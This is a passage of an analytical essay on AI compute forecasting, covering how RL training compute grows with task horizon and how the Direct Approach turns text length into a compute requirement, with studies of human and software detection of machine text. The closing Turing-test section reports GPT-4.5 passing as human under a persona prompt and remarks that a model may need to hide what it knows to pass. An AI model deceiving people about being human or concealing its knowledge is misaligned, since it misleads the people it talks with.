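The MNIST experiment leaves out a problem with long tasks. A model that attempts a long project may never succeed, and then a bigger batch only contains more failures. This doesn't happen with MNIST because a model that labels digits at random still gets about one in ten right, which gives it something to learn from at the start.

Developers now train language models on long attempts, often with a single reward at the end. Zhang's survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), gives typical lengths of 200 to 800 tokens for grade-school maths problems, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for competition maths, and 100,000 to 500,000 or more for fixing software. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance of the reward that follows a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. Zhang rejects any universal multiplier based on horizon alone, because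 the gradient's variance also depends on how the actions are related, which attempts the model makes, and what baseline each reward is compared with.

When every step has to be right, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 10 steps in 35% of attempts and 100 steps in about 0.003%. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) proved in a simplified setting that training directly on chains of H steps requires a batch that grows exponentially with H. If the developer instead starts with short chains and lengthens them as the model masters each stage, the batch only has to grow linearly. Rewarding every correct step has the same effect. Compute still grows faster than in Cotra's multiplication, because the attempts get longer too. If compute per attempt is proportional to its length, the compute for one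 update at the final stage grows as H squared.

They tested the idea on a language model with 3 billion parameters by linking grade-school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next question. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. Training only on five-problem chains lowered this to 1.5%, and training on a random mixture of lengths lowered it to zero. With the same compute, a curriculum that went from one problem to five raised it to 9.8%. Training on chains of up to three problems also improved the model's score on chains of four, from 6.7% to 15.6%. These chains are much shorter than a software project, and the final score is still low, but the experiment shows that the order of training can matter a lot when the task and the compute stay the same.

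In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) argued that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth if it only sees final outcomes, because each later step blurs the connection between an early step and the result. In one example, an inspector with 10,000 final test results can trace faults back through about 47 stages of a factory process, or 72 if each stage preserves slightly more of the signal. Making many attempts in parallel helps only a little, because their outcomes are correlated. Intermediate checks solve the problem, but their number has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process.

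Emadi also cites a contrasting 2025 result by Jia and colleagues, who showed that final outcomes and step-by-step feedback are equivalent up to a polynomial factor if the training attempts cover the relevant situations well enough. Emadi's result applies where coverage gets exponentially worse with length. A language model that already succeeds in a fair share of its attempts plausibly has better coverage than one that starts from nothing.

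Process feedback, which scores the steps as well as the outcome, is also hardest to get for the longest tasks. A checker can often tell whether one line of algebra follows from the last, but, as Zhang points out, whether a web search was a good move depends on what it returns. Developers can train another model to estimate how well an attempt is going. AgentPRM, one such method in Zhang's survey, was eight times as sample-efficient as scoring each step by repeatedly continuing the task from that point.

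### Most of the learning happens one token at a time

Before a language model trains on long tasks, it goes through pretraining, in which it gets feedback on every token. Villalobos suggested estimating the compute for each phase of training separately, with its own horizon, and adding the results. The model can learn language, facts and reasoning in the short-horizon phase, so it only has to learn what is left in the long-horizon phase.

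This makes the simple multiplication inaccurate because the long phase needs far fewer data points than the formula gives for a model of its size. For 3 billion parameters, Cotra's scaling law gives 6.5 × 10^10 data points. Motwani and colleagues used five stages, each with 200 problems and 200 training steps. Even with thousands of attempts per step, that comes to a few million data points, about one ten-thousandth as many. Their model gained only a modest skill, so the comparison doesn't show how much training a transformative model would need. But the scaling law describes learning from scratch, and nobody now trains a language model on long tasks that way.

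The long phase is still an inefficient way to learn. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information each phase provides. During most of pretraining, the next token gives the model about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it gives less than a tenth of a bit. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at least 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining, and an attempt of a million tokens provides at least 3 million times less.

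However, Ord's figures are upper limits, and he notes that a model may learn less than the limit in either phase. He adds that partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that a bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. Bits per token therefore don't convert directly into a multiplier for H.

Some evidence suggests that RL training gives poor returns in practice. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that 10,000 times as much RL training gives about the same gain as using 100 times as much compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objected that the data on RL scaling is thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied.

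Developers have kept increasing this kind of training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, described the laboratories as focused on scaling compute for RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports second-hand that Cursor disclosed using more compute for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model. Neither source gives the share of RL compute that went to long attempts, and Ord notes that the major laboratories don't usually publish the length of their training attempts.

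Even without that share, the totals are far below what multiplying by H predicts. If RL uses ten times as much compute as pretraining, the whole run uses 11 times as much as pretraining alone. The formula would give the same total for an H of 11 tokens, but the attempts may last 10,000 tokens or more. This comparison is based on how much compute developers chose to use, and a transformative model might need a much larger share of long attempts.

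### Linear growth, slower growth or no stable H

The claim that training compute grows linearly with horizon length is well supported only when a developer trains directly on one task, the model can already earn rewards, and the horizon is long enough to account for most of the compute. If success is rare and the only feedback comes at the end of the task, compute can grow much faster than linearly. For models that start with pretraining and move gradually to longer tasks, the evidence favours slower than linear growth. No experiment has measured how much slower over the range that matters to Bio Anchors, from seconds to years.

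There is also a good case that a task has no single H. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that a smaller model overtook a larger one partway through training and later fell behind again. They think the agent first learned to fight nearby enemies, then stopped once it learned to reach the dungeon, which gives more reward but is harder to find. Hilton and colleagues suggested that the horizon may grow during training, as a model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to slower ones. The length of an attempt can also change. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number already made, a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

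The developer's choices also affect H. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied how many actions a language model could take in each training attempt and found that success levelled off beyond a certain limit. Their method, which adjusts the limit to the length of the model's successful attempts, got the best results and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals from recorded behaviour. It reports that imitation training on more distant goals made agents worse at reaching nearby ones, and that RL showed a milder effect that depended on the training objective.

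A model also may not need to train on attempts as long as the tasks it will later do. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any one task in training. If skills carry over in this way, as Cotra allowed they might, the length of a task is a poor guide to the length of the feedback needed to learn it.

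A further difficulty is that more compute may not be enough. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a model's success rate R after RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling depends on the training method. If a task requires a success rate above a method's ceiling, no amount of compute will reach it with that method, so no multiplier can give the compute required. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling. Both fit the existing data well, but in maths their predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and in coding and planning they varied more. Bio Anchors has to extrapolate over many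 orders of magnitude. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for language models, still lists as an open question whether reliability on such tasks scales at all.

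## How does the Direct Approach turn a text length into a compute requirement?

Under the scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu used in the Direct Approach, a model that has to pass for human over ten times as much text needs about three million times as much compute, whereas ten times the horizon length in Bio Anchors requires only ten times as much training compute. The Direct Approach's multiplier is so large because a model's loss falls slowly as the model grows. This multiplier enters at the end of a derivation that begins with a judge reading one token at a time.

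### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a human expert or a model. An ideal judge knows the exact probability that each would write any given token after the preceding ones, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the model would have written the next token with probability 0.04 and the expert with probability 0.02, that token doubles the odds that the model is the author. The judge keeps a running total of the logarithms of these probability ratios. This token adds ln 2, or about 0.69, and a token the expert was more likely to write lowers the total.

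To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, so it stops reading when the total reaches ln 9, about 2.2, in either direction. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) compares the total's path to a random walk with drift. The total rises and falls, but on average each token moves it slightly towards the right answer. This average movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence per token, the average evidence each token gives for telling one probability distribution from the other. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit also used for a language model's loss.

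A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times out of ten. The total therefore ends, on average, at 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76, in the right direction. Dividing that by the evidence per token gives the average amount of reading. For any confidence level γ,

tokens for an ideal judge ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL

At 90% confidence, the judge needs about 176 tokens if each token provides 0.01 nats. At 99% confidence, the numerator rises from 1.76 to 4.5, so the judge needs about 2.6 times as many tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu's appendix at one point gives the stopping threshold as log γ, where the derivation needs the log odds, but their final formula still gives 1.76 at 90%. Liu's simpler version uses ln 10, or about 2.3, for odds of ten to one and ignores the cases where the judge stops at the wrong answer.

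### Human judges are slower

No person knows how much likelier a model is than a chemist to write "however". Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge moves in the same direction as the ideal judge at every token but only a fraction as far. If the person moves one fiftieth as far, reaching the same confidence takes fifty times as much text. This multiple is the slowdown factor, s, and it completes the formula for the text length at which a human judge identifies the model:

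k = 1.76 × s / KL

(One sentence in the paper has k shrinking as the slowdown grows. The paper's own chart has it growing, which is correct.)

The same average also results if people notice only one piece of evidence in fifty, because they then need fifty times as many pieces. For example, a person comparing a painting with a generated image looks for obvious faults, such as a badly drawn hand, while an ideal judge might learn as much from a single pixel.

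Epoch AI had no reliable measurements of s, so it polled its own staff. Their answers gave a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch called this distribution perhaps the most subjective input in the model. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring s with volunteers who reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

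Barnett suggested a rougher method in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. Someone who thinks DeepMind's Chinchilla model can reason coherently for the length of a tweet, but not of a short blog post, should put the slowdown at at least 10 but below 50. One commenter applied this to ChatGPT and got 25 to 75. The method is quick, but it relies on an impression of when the model stops making sense, rather than on the point at which a judge would identify the model.

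Sempere found the constant slowdown irritating, because people who knew they updated fifty times too slowly could simply update faster. He suspected that judges also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. His first objection works against a judge who sees all the evidence but underweights it. It has less force if the judge never notices most of the evidence, since nobody can give more weight to evidence they haven't noticed. Errors are harder to reconcile with a constant slowdown. If all pieces of evidence were equally strong, a judge who misread 49% of them would progress at one fiftieth of the ideal speed, but would also change direction constantly and often end up confident of the wrong answer.

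### From evidence to loss, and from loss to compute

Barnett and Besiroglu get the evidence per token from the training loss. A model's average loss on human text equals the text's entropy (its unpredictability) plus the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. In the scaling law, the loss equals a constant, E, plus the reducible loss. If E is the entropy of human text, the reducible loss must be the KL divergence.

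The Direct Approach is based on how long a person would take to notice that a model's writing isn't human, not on how the model's predictions compare with a person's. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that people are probably worse than any GPT model at predicting the next token, so a low loss can't mark human-level reasoning. Barnett replied that this was a common misunderstanding of the method.

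The remaining step is to find the cheapest model with a given reducible loss. Training takes about C = 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters N against training tokens D. The best division is

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The paper omits the exponent 1/(α+β) from G. With DeepMind's published constants, G should be 1.34, but without the exponent it is 1.20. The omission changes the compute requirement by less than 1%, because the loss hardly varies near the best split of compute between model size and training data.

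A different misprint could matter more. Epoch AI's description of its interactive model gives A as 306, while the table in Convergence Analysis gives DeepMind's value as 406. If the model itself used 306, its estimates of required compute would be less than half what they should be.

Putting the best N and D back into the scaling law, with A at 406, gives

reducible loss ≈ 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154)

Liu has the same relation in the form 1070/C^0.154. Setting the reducible loss equal to 1.76 × s/k and solving for compute gives the whole method in one line:

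C ≈ 6 × (814 × k / (1.76 × s))^6.5

The exponent is 1/α + 1/β. To double k, a developer has to halve both parts of the reducible loss. Halving the part due to model size takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the part due to data takes 11.9 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 91, which Liu rounds to 100. Making the text ten times as long multiplies the compute requirement by 10^6.5, or about three million.

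Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relation between compute and k-performance as linear, and Convergence Analysis repeats the word. The line in their chart is straight because both axes are logarithmic, so "linear" here does not mean that ten times the text requires ten times the compute.

Because k and s appear only as a ratio, raising the slowdown s tenfold lowers the compute requirement by the same factor that raising k tenfold increases it. A judge who is ten times slower therefore lowers the requirement by a factor of three million.

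### The central case

The median of Epoch AI's distribution for k is about 21,000 tokens. With a slowdown of 53, the model's text can reveal at most 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or 0.0044, nats of evidence per token. Training a model to that level takes about 10^35 FLOP. The best use of that compute is to train a model with 4 × 10^15 parameters on 5 × 10^18 tokens, about 16 million times as much text as was used to train GPT-3. If the judge were ideal, with a slowdown of 1, the requirement would be 2 × 10^46 FLOP.

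Liu estimates GPT-4's reducible loss at 0.14 nats per token, roughly thirty times the target. At that loss, an ideal judge would need about 13 tokens to identify GPT-4, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 670.

People who compress language models by storing each parameter with fewer bits measure differences of this size between the compressed copy's predictions and the original's. *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) describes 0.001 to 0.005 nats per token as "very close" and typical of a good 6-bit copy, though it intends these bands for ranking copies, not for measuring what a reader would notice. So in the central case, the model has to match human experts about as closely as a good compressed copy matches its original.

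Liu worked a similar example with quite different inputs: a slowdown of 10, odds of ten to one and a paper of 4,000 words. The judge then needs about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to tell GPT-4's text from a human's. A paper is 27 times as long, so a model that could write one would need two billion times GPT-4's compute, or about 4 × 10^34 FLOP. The result is close to Epoch AI's central case because the ratio of k to s is similar, although Liu's text is much shorter and his judge much quicker.

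Liu and Epoch AI differ more in how they interpret the compute requirement than in its size. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, Liu's model would cost 2 × 10^16 dollars, or 200 years of the world's economic output, and Liu concludes that the first human-level AI will not be a scaled-up GPT. Liu holds prices and algorithms at their 2023 level, while Epoch AI assumes both improve every year and treats the requirement as an upper bound. Liu's conclusion is reasonable for scale alone, and it is compatible with an early date for TAI if algorithms improve quickly or developers find a cheaper method.

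### Why 21,000 tokens?

Epoch AI started from a scientific paper's length of 5,600 tokens (its footnote misprints the conversion as 0.75 tokens per word). It then polled its staff, and Barnett and Besiroglu combined the answers with arithmetic or geometric means, whichever seemed more appropriate. The fitted lognormal distribution has an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The original paper instead gives its 15th and 85th percentiles, which are 3,129 and 141,714 tokens.

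The staff's median k is nearly four times the length of a paper, and only about a quarter of the probability lies below 5,600 tokens. Because of the exponent, the longer median greatly increases the compute requirement. With a slowdown of 53, one paper's length requires about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, around 5,500 times less than the median k.

The text length k is supposed to represent how long a model can think without going wrong. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett described the main difficulty in automating intellectual work as getting a machine to "think reliably over long sequences", long enough to cover the hardest parts of the job. The length of the finished document is an uncertain guide to that. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* gave the example of equations that describe nature, which are short but require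 the person who finds them to keep a great deal in mind. If the relevant length is that of the reasoning, including the failed attempts, k could be many times longer than a paper.

Another commenter pointed out that most science requires looking at the world, which is why people spend so much on equipment. Barnett agreed, and said he was trying to predict when models could reason at a human level over long texts. He added that he hadn't defended the assumption that such models would transform the economy, and that he found it questionable himself. This is a considerable concession, because the choice of k rests on the idea that a model able to write papers could automate research.

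### Why the answer is a ceiling

Barnett and Besiroglu use chess, where k counts moves instead of tokens, to explain why the method gives an upper bound. Suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner than that, so the grandmaster usually can't tell the difference within one game, and the model presumably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster. The compute used to train it is therefore enough to produce a grandmaster-level player. Much less might also be enough, because a program can win without playing like a person.

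The same is true of research, and AI might also transform the economy through other work before it could write convincing papers. Barnett considered the gap between the bound and the true requirement a weakness of the method, because a bound that is far too high would be "fairly useless". Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to exceed a few orders of magnitude if models of this kind remained dominant. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by comparing its predictions with the compute developers actually needed.

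The argument also depends on the quality of the judge. If a beginner can't tell a model from a grandmaster, that shows very little about how well the model plays chess. Barnett and Besiroglu's definition allows the judge tools and unlimited time, so if the judge still can't detect the model, it is safe to infer that the model is competent. The central estimate, however, assumes a judge who is 53 times slower than the ideal. This is harmless if the judge misses only evidence that is irrelevant to competence, such as punctuation habits. If the judge also misses subtle scientific errors, the model can pass without being competent, and 10^35 FLOP is no longer an upper bound. For this reason, Epoch AI's essay treats a low slowdown partly as a demand for a stricter judge and partly as an estimate of human ability.

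### Is E really the entropy of text?

A commenter on Barnett's post argued that E is only the loss that one kind of network, trained in one way on one dataset, would reach in the limit, and that it may be unrelated to the entropy of language. Barnett accepted this description of E but said that E should equal the entropy of language for a sufficiently flexible kind of model. He added that Chinchilla-style models probably aren't flexible enough, partly because they can only use a limited amount of preceding text.

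This matters more than his reply suggests. The central case requires the total evidence per token to be 0.0044 nats. If these models level off even 0.01 nats above the true entropy, the KL divergence can never fall below 0.01, and no amount of compute meets the target. Nobody knows the entropy of English that precisely. DeepMind estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, while one of Epoch's later fits to the same experiments, listed in Convergence Analysis' table, gave 1.82. The difference is about thirty times the target. Liu converted E into bits per character and got 0.54, compared with around 0.8 for most other estimates of English. However, most of those estimates are upper limits, and the conversion depends heavily on how the text is split into tokens.

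The looser claim that a lower loss goes with greater ability has better support. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by David Owen, which found that loss, as predicted from scaling laws, accounted adequately for performance on most of the benchmark tasks it covered. But the study doesn't determine the loss at which models become indistinguishable from scientists.

### What an average can hide

The derivation of the sequential test assumes that samples are independent, but words in a text are not. Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by treating language as stationary (its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading) and ergodic (one very long text is representative of all texts). They acknowledge that real language is neither, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back. Sempere wondered whether a text that reports a new discovery could fit the assumption. A commenter added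 that writing depends on events the model never observed, and thought that ignoring this probably made the forecast too early.

Calculating the average evidence doesn't require these assumptions, because the expected total for a document of any length is the sum of its tokens' expected contributions, even if those contributions depend on one another. The assumptions are used to infer that an individual document's total will be close to the average. This inference fails if most of the evidence comes from a few tokens, which Sempere considered possible. A model's text might be nearly indistinguishable from a person's except for an occasional clear giveaway, like the hands in early AI art.

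Suppose a model writes exactly like an expert, except that one token in a thousand is a blunder no expert would make. When it predicts human text, the fault shows up only as 0.1% too little probability on every correct token, so its reducible loss is 0.001 nats per token. The formula estimates that an ideal judge needs about 1,760 tokens to identify the model, but the judge actually needs about 900 tokens of the model's writing, because one blunder is enough to identify it. This twofold error is small by the standards of these forecasts, and Sempere didn't expect the assumption to matter much.

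The slowdown makes the overestimate of text length much larger. By the formula, a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need 93,000 tokens to identify this model, far more than the 21,000 in the central case, so the model would count as transformative despite making five or six obvious blunders in every paper. If any expert would spot those blunders, a real judge needs only about 1,000 tokens. Indistinguishability may still imply competence here, since the judge does catch the model. The mistake is in the conversion from loss to text length, and it makes the compute requirement too low. The scaling law predicts only the average loss, so a forecaster can't use it to determine whether the last few thousandths of a nat would be spread evenly or concentrated in errors like these.

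The example also shows why it matters which text the loss is measured on. Developers measure loss on human writing, but the judge has to recognise the model's writing. Liu notes that the KL divergences on the two kinds of text are different quantities, but treats them as equal on the ground that the model is close to human. In the example, the divergence is 0.001 nats on human text and infinite on the model's, since an expert would never produce the blunder. Long texts may widen the gap, because the model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* gives the same warning about compressed models, whose small differences on a fixed text can compound when they write at length.

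### From internet text to science

DeepMind fitted its scaling law to text from the internet, and several commenters doubted that it would hold for scientific papers. One suggested that an AI lab might already have used every paper it could find, so that further training on other material would lower the overall loss without improving the model's science. Another thought that a low loss could reflect recalled knowledge more than insight, and proposed testing whether a model given only what Newton knew before his laws of motion could find them. In reply to a similar objection, Barnett said that GPT-3.5 already wrote poems that weren't in its training data, so it had learned to do more than copy. He agreed that he had no scaling data for anything closer to science.

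In the essay for Epoch AI, he later suggested correcting the estimate by adding something like two orders of magnitude of compute. He cited evidence that the exponents of scaling laws are similar for different kinds of data, but the coefficients often differ a lot. With that addition, he thought less than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for a model to match a person over texts longer than an average paper, using 2022 algorithms.

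Under the formula, if A and B were both twice as large for scientific text as for internet text, the compute requirement would rise by a factor of 91, or about two orders of magnitude. If they were ten times as large, it would rise by six and a half orders of magnitude. Barnett's correction is therefore enough only if scientific text has no more than about twice the reducible loss of internet text for the same model and quantity of data.

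### Ten orders of magnitude

The central case lies almost ten orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, and DeepMind fitted the scaling law to models smaller than GPT-4. Sempere noted that the formula has four adjustable constants besides E, enough to fit many curves. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws continue to hold. Data could also run out before compute does. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that low-quality internet text could keep training sets growing until at least 2030 and possibly 2050, and suggests synthetic text, images and video as other sources. It doesn't show that anyone could assemble 5 × 10^18 useful tokens.

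Barnett listed the extrapolation among his method's weaknesses and said he wouldn't put too much trust in the Chinchilla law. He noted that Bio Anchors also extrapolates over many orders of magnitude, which is true, but his method is much more sensitive to errors in the exponents. If α and β were both 10% lower, with the other constants unchanged, his central requirement would rise by a factor of more than 6,000. Lowering the exponent Cotra used for data by 10% would change her requirement by a factor of about 14.

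## How much text do judges need to tell a machine from a human?

The Direct Approach's formula gives predictions that an experiment could test. With Epoch AI's median slowdown of 53, a judge should need about 600 tokens, or 450 words, to become 90% sure whether a human or a model trained with 10^25 FLOP wrote a text. For a model trained with 5 × 10^28 effective FLOP, the judge should need a little over 2,000 tokens. These calculated figures are proportional to the slowdown. Between Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown, the first ranges from about 110 to 3,300 tokens and the second from about 400 to 12,000.

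Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that would narrow this range. A volunteer presses a key to reveal each word of a text and stops when they are 90% confident that it is "artificial" or "human-written". Volunteers get plenty of practice and earn rewards for stopping early and for being well calibrated, meaning right about 90% of the time. The experimenter uses the KL divergence to calculate how many tokens an ideal judge would need, then divides the volunteers' average by that number to get the slowdown. Repeating this with different models and kinds of text would show whether the slowdown is constant, as the method assumes.

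Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Liu thought it would be hard to run, because the ideal judge has to know how likely a person is to write any given phrase, including phrases that appear nowhere in the corpus. Barnett and Besiroglu need only the average evidence per token, but that depends on an uncertain estimate of the entropy of human text. Liu suggested replacing the human author with a second language model, or with the same model at a different level of randomness, so that the experimenter knows every probability exactly. Players would pay a few cents of play money for each further character, then bet on which model was writing. The game would measure the slowdown precisely, but only for telling two machines apart, and people may use quite different clues to tell a machine from a scientist.

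### An estimate from two-minute chats

Liu also used *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game, to roughly estimate the slowdown. Players chatted for two minutes, then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. By Liu's count, each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens, and players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. An ideal judge should get 0.14 nats of evidence per token from GPT-4, so Liu estimated a slowdown of between 5 and 14.

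That calculation treats a player who is right 60% of the time as having reached odds of 6 to 4 in the right direction. But 40% of such guesses are wrong, and the evidence behind them has to count against the total. Barnett and Besiroglu's stopping formula allows for this. Rearranged, it gives

s = n × KL / [(2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ))]

where n is the number of tokens read and γ is the share of correct verdicts. The term 2γ − 1 makes little difference at 90% accuracy but a great deal near 50%. With it, Liu's figures give a slowdown of 12 to 86, a range that includes Epoch AI's median.

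The conversion is still rough. The game ended on a timer, so players couldn't choose when to stop, which can make the estimate of s up to about twice its true value. GPT-4 was also only one of several bots in the game, and the training compute of the others was unpublished.

### Readers and base models

The formula describes a base model, which has learned to predict human text without further training. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested such a model in an experiment close to the proposed one. They showed people 16 tokens from a web page or from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. They then doubled the length of the excerpt and asked again, continuing up to 192 tokens. Untrained raters hired online were right about half the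 time on the longest excerpts. University students who had first worked through ten examples together were right over 70% of the time.

In one condition, GPT-2 drew each token at random from its full set of predictions, as the formula assumes, and the students' accuracy was 71%. According to the scaling law, a model of this size has a reducible loss of at least 0.39 nats per token, however much data it trains on. The students' slowdown was therefore at least about 200.

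The formula does much worse for untrained readers of GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI reported that people identified about 86% of deliberately bad machine-written news articles but were right only about 52% of the time with GPT-3's. The articles averaged about 200 words, or 270 tokens. GPT-3's size and training data imply a reducible loss of 0.31 nats per token, so the formula predicts that a judge with a slowdown of 53 would be 90% sure after about 300 tokens. The observed accuracy implies a slowdown of about 26,000. This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy because the judges were so close to guessing. An accuracy of 54% would have reduced it to 6,500, still more than a hundred times Epoch AI's median.

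*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, a game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing and usually switched to machine-generated text. Players identified the exact sentence where the switch happened in 23.4% of 21,646 rounds, compared with 10% expected by chance. They found text from a small version of GPT-2 easier to spot than text from a version with 13 times as many parameters, as the Direct Approach would predict.

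Another result from the game is harder to reconcile with the formula. Further training on recipes lowered one model's loss on recipes by 0.63 nats per token, several times GPT-4's entire reducible loss. The formula implies that its recipes should have become much harder to detect, but players found them slightly easier to detect. This doesn't cleanly refute the formula, because the game restricted the model to its most likely words, while the loss measures its full range of predictions. It does show that loss can improve a lot without making a difference that readers notice.

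### Are human judges slow, or mistaken?

Barnett and Besiroglu suggest that the slowdown occurs because people either underweight evidence or overlook most of it. These two explanations predict different results when a judge has to guess.

A judge who underweights evidence is too cautious, but still favors the right answer whenever the ideal judge does. In 192 tokens from GPT-2, the evidence averages more than 70 nats, which is overwhelming. Dividing it by 200 would leave the judge unsure but would hardly ever change the guess, so the students should have been right nearly every time. They were right only 71% of the time, so they must have missed or misread most of the evidence.

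Some judges do seem to misread the text, as Sempere suspected. Ippolito and colleagues' untrained raters could answer "definitely" or "possibly", and over 70% of their "definitely" answers were for a human author, although a machine wrote half the passages. Judges who had noticed little would have been unsure, but these raters were confident and wrong, so more text would not necessarily have helped them.

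### Software and the theory of detection

Software detects machine text better than most people, but it isn't an ideal judge either. Ippolito and colleagues trained a detector based on BERT, a language model that classifies text. It correctly classified 192-token excerpts as human or machine text 79% of the time when GPT-2 sampled from its full set of predictions. By the same conversion, the detector's slowdown was about 100 or more. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) tested other detectors on texts of 10 to 200 tokens and found that extra length helped less beyond about 75 to 100 tokens.

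Theory gives some idea of how the required amount of text should grow as models improve. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured the difference between human and machine text by the total variation distance, δ. It is zero if the two sources are identical and one if no text could come from both. With even starting odds, the best possible detector makes the wrong choice on a single sample with probability (1 − δ)/2, so at δ = 0.1 it is wrong 45% of the time. Given many independent samples, the detector needs a number of them on the order of

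n ≈ (1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − ε))

where ε is the target score on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Halving δ quadruples the number of samples. When small differences are spread evenly through the text, KL divergence is proportional to δ², so this agrees with the Direct Approach's rule that reading time is proportional to 1/KL. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version for dependent samples, which requires more of them because each repeats some of what the others show.

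The Direct Approach presents 1/δ² as the number of samples a detector needs, but it is better understood as a number that is always enough. If a model makes one obvious blunder every thousand tokens, δ is 0.001 per token and 1/δ² is a million, yet a judge will usually identify the model within a few thousand tokens.

In the paper's experiments, a simple classifier's score rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it saw two passages from the same source instead of one. Rewriting the machine's text with paraphrasing software lowered detection by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer texts.

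These results assume that someone knows or can learn the two distributions. The test in Chen and Wang's (2024) *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* needs only a detector's scores and a collection of human texts. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the difference between each new text's score and that of a human text. To keep false alarms below 5%, it declares the source a machine only when its money has grown twentyfold. The upper limit on the expected number of texts it needs rises steeply as the average scores of human and machine texts get closer together. Like the Direct Approach's judge, the test can stop as soon as it has enough evidence, but it counts whole texts rather than tokens.

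However, Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that although a longer text never makes the best possible detector less accurate, the detector's error falls to zero only if the additional text keeps supplying evidence. If a model and a scientist differed only in how they opened a paper, reading the rest would add nothing. Schnell also argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. Anyone using the Direct Approach therefore has to specify which experts the model is imitating, and that choice affects both the ideal judge's reading time and the slowdown.

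### Why chatbots are a poor test

Most recent detection studies use chatbots, whose developers train them further after pretraining to follow instructions and give useful answers. This training makes their writing less like ordinary human text. A chatbot can therefore become more competent and also easier to recognise, and the scaling law for pretraining loss doesn't predict how recognisable it will be.

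Jones and Bergen (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025) ran 1,023 games with undergraduates and online participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without this persona. The prompt made this difference, since the model's training compute was the same. A judge with an extremely large slowdown s would still be right half the time, so no value of s can explain why interrogators were right in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

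Without a persona, GPT-4o passed for human in 21% of games. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, did so in 23%, although GPT-4o was far more capable. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who identified the human by something the human didn't know. To pass, a model may have to hide what it knows, which is the opposite of what an employer would want from an automated scientist.

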